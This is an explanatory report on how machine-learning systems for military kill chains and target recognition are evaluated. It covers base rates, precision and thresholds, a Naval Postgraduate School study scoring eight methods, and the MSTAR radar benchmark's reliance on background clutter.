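# Evaluating machine learning for military kill chain functions and targeting decisions

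## Kill chains, machine learning and the measurement of error

A kill chain is the sequence of linked decisions and actions a military needs to attack a target, from detecting it to judging the result. The US military's usual version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The wording dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible early in the next century to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

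Militaries now use software built with machine learning at most of these steps. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers do not write the procedure themselves but let a model learn one from many examples, with corrections when its output is wrong. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, that US forces fighting Iran used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. If one identification in a hundred were wrong, twenty of those targets would be the wrong ones, so it matters how evaluators measure the error rate.

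### The six steps

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out F2T2EA as the procedure for dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets found too late to be included in the day's planned strikes. One such target might be a truck carrying a rocket launcher.

In the find step, a drone camera scanning a road picks up a vehicle-sized object under some trees, which at this point is only a candidate target. In the fix step, operators use more sensors to confirm that the object is a launcher and to locate it precisely enough for an attack. The track step keeps the launcher in view when it drives off. The target step is mostly desk work. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon that can produce it, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step in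 the chain. In the engage step, someone confirms that the launcher is hostile and orders the attack, and a crew carries it out. In the assess step, analysts use sensors to examine what is left and judge whether the attack had the intended effect or needs repeating.

In practice, the steps on this list overlap and sometimes repeat. An armed drone may find and fix a target almost at once, staff can do much of the target step during tracking, and if the track is lost, everyone has to return to fix and sometimes to find. Others divide the sequence differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use four broad phases that begin with setting goals, while researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School counted 28 separate functions.

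Machine learning produces different kinds of output for different steps of the kill chain. For finding, it supplies detections, such as a box around something in an image or an alert that a place has changed since last week. For fixing and tracking, it supplies classifications, such as "launcher", "lorry" or "same vehicle as before". Software that detects or classifies military objects in sensor data is called automatic target recognition. Rankings and recommendations are used mainly in the target step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give the example of software that shows an army corps's artillery officer the likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best able to do it. After the strike, a damage-assessment model can compare images and label a building or vehicle as destroyed, damaged or intact.

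Some of these outputs are easier to score than others. A detection is right or wrong, at least in principle, and anyone who knows what was actually there can check it. A weapon recommendation may have no single correct answer, because two competent officers may disagree about the best weapon for a job. The standard error measures therefore suit detections and classifications best.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

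Most of the software described so far is decision support, which gathers information or recommends options while a person keeps the formal decision. By contrast, the US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), uses almost the same words. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this definition includes missile interceptors and even landmines, some of which are decades old and use no machine learning. Britain's defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t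 Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term means.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software matters for the study of error because a wrong output leads to harm differently in each. Blanchard and Bruun observe that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. How much protection that person offers is an open question because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

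David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, but a system can easily switch from one role to the other. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the configuration and the rules of engagement can determine which kind of system a Patriot is on a given day.

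### Counting errors

Take a classifier that answers one question about each object it examines: is this military or not? There are four possible outcomes.

- True positive (TP): the object is military and the system flags it.
- False positive (FP): the object is not military and the system flags it anyway.
- True negative (TN): the object is not military and the system leaves it alone.
- False negative (FN): the object is military and the system misses it.

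The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged objects that really are military.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of military objects that the system flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-military objects that it wrongly flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of military objects among everything it examines.

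In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military, so the base rate is 1%. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 military objects and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, and the rest mark objects that are not targets.

Both of the system's rates look respectable, but the 5% applies to a group 99 times larger than the group to which the 90% applies. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this difference. The system is right about 9,495 objects in 10,000, or roughly 95%, while a system that never flagged anything would score 99%. The Department of Defense gives the example of an imaginary terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which is 99.99999% accurate and useless. In its teaching material on classifiers,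 Google advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

Written out in full, the dependence on the base rate is:

Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall held at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision is about 95% at a base rate of 50%, 67% at 10%, and less than 2% at 0.1%. A developer who tests on images in which half the vehicles are military can therefore report 95% precision in good faith, while the same model may have a precision of only 15% over a town where 1% of the vehicles are military. This is a simple form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1% without losing recall, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its current rate.

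The arithmetic is perhaps easier to follow in odds. A military object triggers a flag 90% of the time and any other object 5% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds that an object is military by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, still far from even. Operators make rough corrections of this kind in their heads. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator who knows the context might correct the first figure to 90% and the second to 0.01%.

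The operator in that example lacks a calibrated score. A model is calibrated if 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 are military, and likewise for every other score. In symbols, P(military | score = s) = s. Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of military objects. Calibration depends on the base rate, just as precision does. A score of 0.8 that was exactly right on a half-military test set corresponds to a probability of about 4% when only 1% of objects are military, even if the objects look the same as those in the test set. Calibration is also not enough by itself. In the example of the 10,000 objects, a model that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding targets, because it would not distinguish military objects from the others.

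### Moving the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a strike, describes a system that rates a town's residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the opposing army and classes everyone at seven or above as a member. The man at the centre of the story scores seven. If the army using the system had set the threshold at eight, the system would have classed him as a civilian.

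Lowering the threshold catches more real targets and raises more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Here is how that might look for the same 10,000 objects, again with invented figures:

| Threshold | Military objects flagged | Military objects missed | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

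Testers often plot recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They can compare models by their curves, but they must still choose a threshold for the model they use. Raising the threshold lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. It usually increases precision, though Google notes that precision may not increase at every step.

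No statistic is enough to decide which threshold to use. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is highest in the table at the high threshold (0.46, against 0.26 for the middle one and 0.09 for the low one). But that threshold misses 40 of the 100 military objects, which a crew defending a city against missiles would be unlikely to accept, and a commander choosing targets for bombs might reject all three rows. The Department of Defense is sceptical of such combined scores because they give precision and recall equal weight, which decision-makers do not do for most real missions.

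The right threshold also depends on the step. In the find step, a false positive may waste only an analyst's time if someone catches it in the fix step, so a low threshold can make sense. In the engage step, a false positive is an attack on the wrong object. A single precision figure for "the system" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which step it applies to and what comes after it.

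### Errors along the chain

If each of six steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so more than one attempt in four fails at one or more steps. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.1%.

The 74% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. In general, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and after the first step those chances can differ from 95%. Without independence, the chance that six steps at 95% all succeed could be anywhere from 70%, if their failures never coincided, to 95%, if they always did. Steps that share a weakness may therefore have a higher overall success rate than 74%.

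Later steps in a kill chain are supposed to catch earlier mistakes, but a check cannot do so if it relies on the same faulty source. Suppose a farmer's lorry is carrying irrigation pipes. A drone's camera shows a vehicle with tubes on its back, and the detector flags it. A classifier using the same footage labels it a launcher, and the tracker follows it without error. Staff at the target step follow procedure and consult the no-strike list, find no entry for the lorry, and approve the strike, which hits it as planned. The same camera then shows burnt tubes, and the damage model wrongly records a launcher destroyed.

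Suppose a second classifier, with the same 90% recall and 5% false positive rate, examines only the 585 objects that the first one flagged. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it passes 81 of the 90 military objects and about 25 of the 495 others, and precision rises from 15% to roughly three quarters. If it uses the same blurred image and repeats the first model's mistakes, it passes all 585 and precision stays at 15%. In both cases, every object that passes has nominally been confirmed twice. The U.S. Air Force accepts that the find and fix steps may need no additional sensors when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, which saves time but removes the second source.

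### Four levels of testing

A figure such as 90% recall also depends on what the testers tested. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) divides testing into four levels, which cover the model, its integration into a system, its fit with the people who use it, and its performance in operations. If the fourth level is widened to include the effects of actual use in war, the levels are a good guide to the evidence on targeting software, which differs mainly in which levels it covers.

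Testing a model means giving it labelled data and counting the outcomes. This is cheap and repeatable, and it produces exactly the ratios defined above, but it is also the kind of test least like war. The Department of Defense warns that a model isolated in a laboratory is likely to behave quite differently in real use.

A test of the whole system also covers the cameras, data links, databases and displays. Parts that work well alone can behave unexpectedly together, and even a dirty lens can spoil a model's performance. Testers at this level often measure reliability, which the department's guidebook defines as the probability that a system performs its function under stated conditions for a stated time. People often omit those conditions when they quote the number. Sometimes testers can only test the whole system, because the government has bought a product whose model it cannot examine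 separately.

Testing the human-machine team means asking whether people decide better with the software than without it. Testers look at workload, whether users know the system's limits, and whether they rely on it about as much as its performance justifies. The guidebook recommends testing with representative service members rather than engineers or "golden" crews. A model's score alone reveals very little about how the team will perform. A precision of 15% may be workable for analysts who have time to reject eleven flags in thirteen. But at three minutes a flag, the time the analyst gets in the Airwars story, 585 flags take 29 hours to review, and an analyst without those hours will start approving flags without reviewing them.

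The effects of use are the hardest to test. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes operational testing as "representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries". That is about as close as a test can come to actual use, but it does not establish whom the weapons will hit in a war, or whether more or fewer civilians will die than would have died without the software. Performance can also drift as opponents adapt, surroundings change and the software is updated, so the Department of Defense recommends continued measurement after a system enters service.

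The assess step, as the U.S. Air Force describes it, compares the result of an attack with the effect that planners wanted on the target. That comparison does not supply the missing data, because it does not show whether the object was a proper target. To determine that, someone has to find out afterwards who or what was really there.

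## The Naval Postgraduate School study that scored eight methods

Someone has to decide what kind of model to build, and for which part of the kill chain, before anyone can measure the model's precision or recall. In December 2021 six master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California tried to make that choice systematically for naval air and missile defence. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) divided the kill chain into 28 functions, scored eight methods for each function on four criteria and matched each function with its highest-scoring method. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, gave a shorter account in the March 2023 issue of the *Naval Engineers Journal*. Bonnie Johnson and John Green had advised the students.

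The students evaluated the methods entirely on paper, without training or running any models, so the study comes before all four levels of testing. They wanted to relieve overloaded crews like that of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Both the report and the paper wrongly give the year as 1998.

### From six steps to 28 functions

The students began with the six F2T2EA steps and the 17 functions identified in an earlier project at the same school, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020). Burns and colleagues used the flow charts in the US military's joint targeting manual to expand the list to 28 functions: three for find, seven for fix, five for track, six for target, five for engage and two for assess. They wanted each function to be distinct enough to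 have its own method.

Even at this level, some functions cover much more than others. "Issue order" is a single message, while "identify", one of the seven functions in the fix step, can be done in several ways. A crew may identify an aircraft by sight, by its electronic reply to a friend-or-foe signal, by whether it keeps to agreed airspace rules, or through the automatic identification built into a system such as Aegis, which US warships use for air defence. The outcome is one of seven labels, including "assumed friend", "suspect" and "hostile".

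These are the eight methods:

- Linear regression fits a straight-line relationship in order to predict a number, such as the minutes until a missile arrives.
- Logistic regression estimates the probability that an object belongs to a category.
- Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items without knowing in advance what the groups are.
- Association searches records for if-then regularities.
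- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of splits.
- A neural network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable calculations and can learn very complicated patterns.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, one that produces fake examples and one that tries to spot them.
- Naïve Bayes applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the input features are independent of each other.

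The list is a little uneven, since GANs are made of neural networks and "clustering" covers many different algorithms. It dates from 2021 and does not include any large language models.

### Four questions and a scorecard

The team answered four questions about each function. The first was whether its output should be a number, a category, clusters or if-then rules. The second was whether the data allowed supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. Supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer, unsupervised learning needs no labels, and reinforcement learning relies on feedback. The third was whether an explanation of the result was mandatory, desirable or unnecessary. The fourth was how many input features, such as speed or altitude, the model had to handle (up to 9, 10 to 99, or at least 100).

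Each possible answer has its own table of scores. A method gets +1 if it is well suited, 0 if it is usable but not ideal, and −1 if it is ill suited. For example, if explanation is mandatory, clustering, association and both kinds of regression get +1. Random forests and naïve Bayes get 0 because their explanations may be too complicated to be useful, and neural networks and GANs get −1 because their inner workings are hidden. But if there are 100 or more features, neural networks and GANs get +1 and the other six methods get −1.

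Function 25, "confirm impact", is the paper's worked example. Sensors have followed a weapon to its target, and the crew needs to know whether it hit. The team decided that this function needs clusters as output, has no labelled data, must explain its result and uses fewer than ten features. The last column below shows the total without the explanation criterion.

| Method | Output | Learning | Explanation | Features | Total | Total without explanation |
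|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Association | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear regression | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Random forest | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural networks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| GANs | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Clustering scores highest with 4, while neural networks and GANs tie for last with −1. Without the explanation criterion, clustering still leads with 3, but neural networks rise to 0, tying with logistic regression and four other methods, and linear regression comes last.

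In this scorecard, the explanation criterion affects only the order of the methods below first place, but in others it determines which method comes first. Burns and colleagues printed scorecards for 27 functions ("validate detection" has none). Without the explanation criterion, neural networks share first place in ten of them, including "classify", "identify" and "select attack option". Giving explanation a smaller weight would not have the same effect, because in those ten functions neural networks only tie with the winners on the other three criteria combined, so any weight on explanation, however small, puts them behind.

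The team treated explanation as mandatory in all 27 scorecards, although its own notes on eight of the functions call it only "desired". The students sensibly cared about explanation because people who act on a recommendation need to understand where it came from. But −1 is an odd penalty for failing a mandatory requirement, because a method can earn the point back on another criterion. A strict requirement would exclude neural networks from the start. Treating explanation as a preference would mean choosing and defending a weight for it, whereas the study weights all four criteria equally.

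The number of features matters even less. The team assumed fewer than ten features for 23 of the 27 functions, and every method scores +1 in that range. The output and learning criteria therefore determine nearly all of the ranking, and a short rule gives the top-scoring method for every function. The method is clustering when there are no labelled data. With labelled data, it is association if the output is if-then rules, linear regression if it is a number, and either logistic regression or association if it is a category.

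Some of the scoring is close to circular. Once the team has decided that a function needs if-then rules, association is almost certain to score highest, because it gets +1 for that output and the other seven methods get −1. The team does the real evaluation when it decides what the function needs, and the report gives only a few lines of assumptions per function for that step.

### The map and the 13 topics

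This is the final map, with all 28 functions.

| Step | Clustering | Association | Logistic regression or association | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Initial detection; battle damage assessment detection; re-task detection | | | |
| Fix | Characterise; locate | Define target; validate detection; disseminate target information | Classify; identify | |
| Track | Generate or update track | Assess blue force proximity; validate target | | Sort; determine target urgency |
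| Target | Maintain track | Verify rules of engagement | Nominate engagement option; select attack option | Prioritise target; determine time available |
| Engage | Track weapon; confirm impact | Issue order | | Attack target; task re-attack |
| Assess | Conduct dynamic assessment; evaluate | | | |

("Blue force" means friendly units, and "re-task detection" is a detection by a sensor that operators have diverted from another job.)

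Clustering scored highest for 11 functions, association for seven, and linear regression for six. Association and logistic regression tied for the highest score on another four. Random forests, neural networks, GANs and naïve Bayes did not score highest for any function. Burns and colleagues conclude that neural networks and GANs "demonstrated a significant lack of suitability". That wording is strong, given that nobody had tested either method on these functions.

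Johnson and colleagues also reviewed 13 broader topics and assessed how each might help, without scoring them. Several concern how people and data fit into the system: explainable AI, human-machine teaming, data management, feature engineering (turning raw data into useful inputs) and the fusion of data from different sensors. Others concern reasoning or decision-making, such as game theory, decision theory, utility functions, fuzzy logic (which allows statements to be partly true) and reasoning about space and time. The list also includes genetic algorithms, predictive and prescriptive analytics, and federated learning, in which several computers train a model on separate data.

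Some of the suggestions are quite specific. Utility functions, which rank options by preference and risk, could help with four named functions, including "prioritise target" and "select attack option". Game theory might let a decision aid play out both sides' moves during a battle. Genetic algorithms could generate various courses of action, and evolutionary algorithms could determine which are most effective. However, the review describes these techniques as novel and says the research may be useful for future kill chains. The review lists ideas to pursue but gives no way to rank them.

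### Checking the scores

Johnson and colleagues call their analysis "quantitative", which is accurate only in that it contains numbers. They are open about the weakness of those numbers, writing that the team "made subjective determinations" when it applied the scoring criteria.

The students published every scorecard, and some are inconsistent. All six functions matched to linear regression list their output type as "quantitative", but the note under each describes sorting data into "predefined categorical values", which is the report's definition of a qualitative output. If the notes are right, all six functions would go to logistic regression and association, leaving none for linear regression. In at least one case the note is probably wrong, since "determine time available" requires a number, but it is hard to tell which entries the team intended.

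Association has a similar problem. The scoring treats it as a supervised method, but an appendix to the same report correctly describes it as a form of unsupervised learning. If it received the same learning scores as clustering, it would lose its share of first place in four functions and gain a share in the two functions of the assess step. The scoring also contains a few addition errors, but none of them changes a winner.

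A more serious problem is that none of the criteria concerns how often a method gives the right answer. Burns and colleagues include an appendix with an illustrative classifier that labels 259 objects as foe or not foe, with a precision of 93% and a recall of 91%, but they don't use such measures in the scorecards. To score accuracy, they would also have had to choose a base rate of foes. In their example, 88 of the 259 objects are foes, about a third. If only 1% were, the same classifier's precision would be about 21%.

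For the functions assigned to clustering, it is unclear what would count as an error. A clustering algorithm can sort the sensor data from many missile shots into two groups, but it does not label either group "hit". Until someone labels the groups, testers have no false positives or false negatives to count. They also cannot measure recall without labelled examples of hits and misses, which the team assumed did not exist for "confirm impact".

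The study's four criteria also don't account for how serious an error would be, so a mistake in "sort" counts the same as a mistake in "verify rules of engagement". Jones and colleagues had earlier rated the risk of each of their 17 functions, with "assess blue proximity" and "select attack option" as high and "initial detection" as low, and used the ratings to decide how much to automate. The later study also has no score for robustness, meaning how well a method copes with jamming, decoys or unfamiliar conditions, although it does discuss opponents who poison training data.

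### Deep networks and hand-written rules

The students' map looks strangest when compared with the software that militaries use. It assigns detection to clustering, and classification to logistic regression or association, but developers now build image recognition almost entirely with deep neural networks. Burns and colleagues themselves name computer vision as a field that uses these networks. According to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here*, the Pentagon's Project Maven processes drone imagery and video to detect potential targets automatically.

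Much of this difference comes from the assumed number of features. A ship's radar may describe an aircraft by its speed, altitude, heading and a handful of other values. With so few inputs, logistic regression is a reasonable choice and may do as well as a neural network. By contrast, even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input values. If "classify" is rescored with at least 100 features and every other answer unchanged, neural networks tie for first place with logistic regression and association, at 2 points each. If explanation is also merely desirable, neural networks win outright with 3 points.

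The scores for "confirm impact" also change if a navy has labelled photographs of targets that its weapons hit and missed, and treats the function as choosing a category for each new image. The scores are then the same as in the "classify" example with explanation mandatory. Clustering, which led the original scorecard with 4 points, falls to 1, behind neural networks. The same score tables can therefore support a neural network or rule one out, depending on which sensor the evaluators have in mind.

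Association is a doubtful choice for "verify rules of engagement", whatever the sensor. The students illustrate the method with Amazon's suggestions to shoppers who have similar purchase histories. Applied to naval records, it might show that crews fired on 95% of fast, low-flying aircraft that gave no friend-or-foe reply. Rules of engagement set out what crews may do, but a rule learned from these records would describe what past crews did and repeat any violations.

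Fielded air defences use if-then rules that engineers wrote. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that Aegis and Patriot run on deterministic code, so engineers can trace why an input produced a particular output. Ordinary code was not among the eight methods, so the scoring could not show that a function needs no machine learning.

Jones and colleagues had allowed for that possibility a year earlier. They assigned "issue orders" and four other functions to an "event procedure", a step that runs automatically when something triggers it. The rest of their map is also very different from the later team's. They proposed data fusion and fuzzy reasoning for initial detection, where the later team chose clustering, and decision theory for prioritising targets, where the later team chose linear regression. None of the eight methods appears in their map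 by name. The two teams worked at the same school under the same lead adviser, Bonnie Johnson, but they started from different lists of methods and used different criteria, which seem to have determined most of their choices.

In the hardest scenario of the earlier team's simulation, a fast missile arrived after about a minute and a half, and a fully automated system completed the engagement in time in 835 of 1,000 runs. The simulation measured time, relying on assumed time savings from automation, and did not test whether any of the proposed methods would have classified the missile correctly.

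### A function-by-function design

Johnson and colleagues also criticize their own map because scoring methods one function at a time "presupposes a particular design solution" and restricts the future architecture of decision aids. The criticism is fair, since a modern image detector can find, locate and classify an object in a single pass, which covers at least three of the 28 functions. An engineer who followed the map would build separate components for those three, using clustering for two and logistic regression or association for the third, and would then have to connect them. Combining the best method for each function may not produce the best system, particularly when one component passes its errors to the next.

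The procedure is still useful because its questions are explicit and its score tables are public. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can change it and see how the ranking changes, as the recalculations above do, which is harder with an expert's unexplained recommendation. The same answers always produce the same totals, but nobody has shown that different people would give the same answers. This would be easy to test by having several teams answer the four questions independently for the same functions. Johnson and colleagues describe the work as a starting point for research, and it could be used to draw up a shortlist of methods, which would then have to be tested on real data.

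### From the Navy to the Army

*Targeting at Machine Speed* (Crifasi, 2025) adapts the map for the US Army. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army chief warrant officer who specialised in targeting, wrote the article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, which reprinted it in *The Autonomy Papers* (2026). Army brigades and divisions organise targeting in four phases, "decide, detect, deliver, assess", instead of the six steps of F2T2EA, and Crifasi suggests AI methods for each phase.

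The article proposes game theory, decision trees and logistic regression for the decide phase, in which staff set priorities and work out what the enemy may do. For the detect phase, it proposes pattern association, anomaly detection, sensor fusion and deep learning. Optimisation algorithms and prescriptive analytics would match weapons to targets in the deliver phase, and clustering and explainable AI would help to judge damage in the assess phase. These proposals draw on the 13 topics as well as the scored map, but depart from the map by including deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Deep learning fits current practice in image recognition better than the study's own result does.

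Crifasi overstates the study's strength by saying that it examined the eight methods with "empirical methods of analysis". The scorecards also do not support the reasons the article gives for rejecting some of the methods. For example, the article says that random forests were incapable of explanation when asked to justify their targeting solutions. The students did not run such a test, and they gave random forests a middling 0 for explanation because the method's results can be explained, but perhaps not simply enough.

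Neural networks scored poorly on explanation in all 27 scorecards. Crifasi writes that they also need vast labelled datasets, which are often unavailable in the field. They lost a point for lack of labels in 11 scorecards, but so did every other method except clustering. In the other 16, the team assumed that labelled data existed and gave neural networks full marks for learning.

The objection to naïve Bayes is stronger. Crifasi writes that the method "exhibited a tendency" to treat speed, altitude and heading as independent. Those values are often related, and a model that ignores the relationship can count the same evidence twice. But naïve Bayes assumes independence by definition, and none of the study's criteria penalised it for this. Someone who had read only the article would reasonably think that researchers had run all eight methods on targeting data and seen some fail.

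## The MSTAR radar image benchmark

Researchers have tested classifiers on real radar images of military vehicles since the 1990s, most often with a public collection called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released it in the late 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in this type of radar image still use it.

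MSTAR is a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images split into training and test sets. Because everyone uses the same images, researchers can compare a new method's accuracy with published results for older methods. MSTAR covers only the first of the CDAO's four levels of testing, which tests the model by itself.

### Ten vehicles and two degrees

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into one detailed picture. It works at night and in almost any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where it blocked the beam. Radar engineers call the ground around the vehicle clutter.

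The standard test has ten classes. Eight are Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, such as the T-72 tank, and the other two are a lorry and a bulldozer. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) describes the procedure. A model trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle), and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. The two sets otherwise differ very little, since both show the same vehicles in the same configuration, standing in the same places, from almost the same directions.

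Scores on MSTAR are so high that there is little room left to show that a new method is better. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) found that published methods averaged 96.5% on the version that includes several variants of two of the vehicles, and 99.1% on an easier version with one variant of each vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) reported 99.1% for a modern network on the full set, or about 29 mistakes in 3,203 images.

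Researchers also use harder tests, known as extended operating conditions, in which the test images differ from the training images in an important way. They may choose a steeper angle or another variant of the vehicle, add noise, lower the resolution or hide part of the target. The most common of these tests has training images at 17° and test images at 30° and 45°, and uses only three vehicles, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give average accuracies of about 98% at 30° and 76% at 45°, where individual methods ranged from 36% to 92%.

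*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the classic recognition system into three stages: searching a large scene for possible targets, rejecting false alarms, and naming what is left. MSTAR's standard test covers only the naming, because someone has already found each vehicle and centered it in the image. Even a perfect score would not show that a system can find targets or reject false alarms.

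Every test image also contains one of the ten vehicles. The original collection includes a decoy object, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that most researchers leave it out, so their tests have no true negatives. Without true negatives, researchers can't calculate a false positive rate, let alone the model's precision over a real landscape. A standard ten-class model would have to label a farmer's lorry loaded with pipes as one of the ten vehicles.

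### The ground around the vehicle

If a tank stands on the same patch of grass in training and in testing, a model can score well by recognising the grass. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were exploiting this shared background, or clutter, in MSTAR. Researchers can test for the problem by erasing the vehicle from the images and checking whether a model can still name it. If the background contained no information about the vehicle's class, accuracy would drop to about 10%, the level of guessing.

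Shaya trained a ConvNeXt network on images with a central square set to zero, and masked the test images the same way. When the square covered 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, only a frame 16 pixels wide remained, but the network still identified the masked vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. In the opposite test, which erased everything outside a central square of 64 by 64 pixels, its accuracy was 98.5%.

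A model can therefore score high using only the vehicle, and fairly high using only the ground. The second result shows that the ground contains much of the information needed to classify the vehicle, but not how much a model trained on whole images relies on it. To find that out, researchers have to alter the images they give a trained model. Belloni and colleagues did this in a 2021 study that Shaya summarises. Their classifier's score fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter, and to 27% when they masked the target instead. Some of the fall may be due to the blank areas, which were not in the training images.

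Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a figure on each region's contribution. They divided every image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C). For each of the eight possible combinations they kept those regions, replaced the rest with faint noise, and recorded the model's score v for the correct class. The contribution of the clutter is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing out credit among players. With three regions, it is:

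φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the increase in the score when clutter is added to the regions already present, and the weights average these increases over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. In the network at 50%, the target accounted for only 27%. That network also had the highest test accuracy of the eight, at 98.2%, so a buyer choosing among them by MSTAR score would have picked the one that depended most on clutter.

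The same study offers a partial explanation. The ratio of a target's brightness to that of its surroundings differs between classes, but within each class it is similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues varied that ratio at random, the clutter contributed less, although the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

### New scenes, angles and sensors

Tanks in a war will appear against different backgrounds from the grass where DARPA's contractors imaged them for MSTAR. To measure the effect of such changes, Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built a much larger dataset, ATRNet-STAR. It contains drone radar images of 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. Shaya points out that the advertised total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate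 systems. All the vehicles are civilian, so the results provide some evidence of how recognition fails but do not give an error rate for tanks.

Liu and colleagues tested ten classification models. The first row below shows their standard test, a random 70/30 split of the images. In each of the other rows, one condition differs between training and testing. Guessing would score about 2.5%.

| What changes | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten models |
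|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random 70% | Other 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | X band | Ku band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
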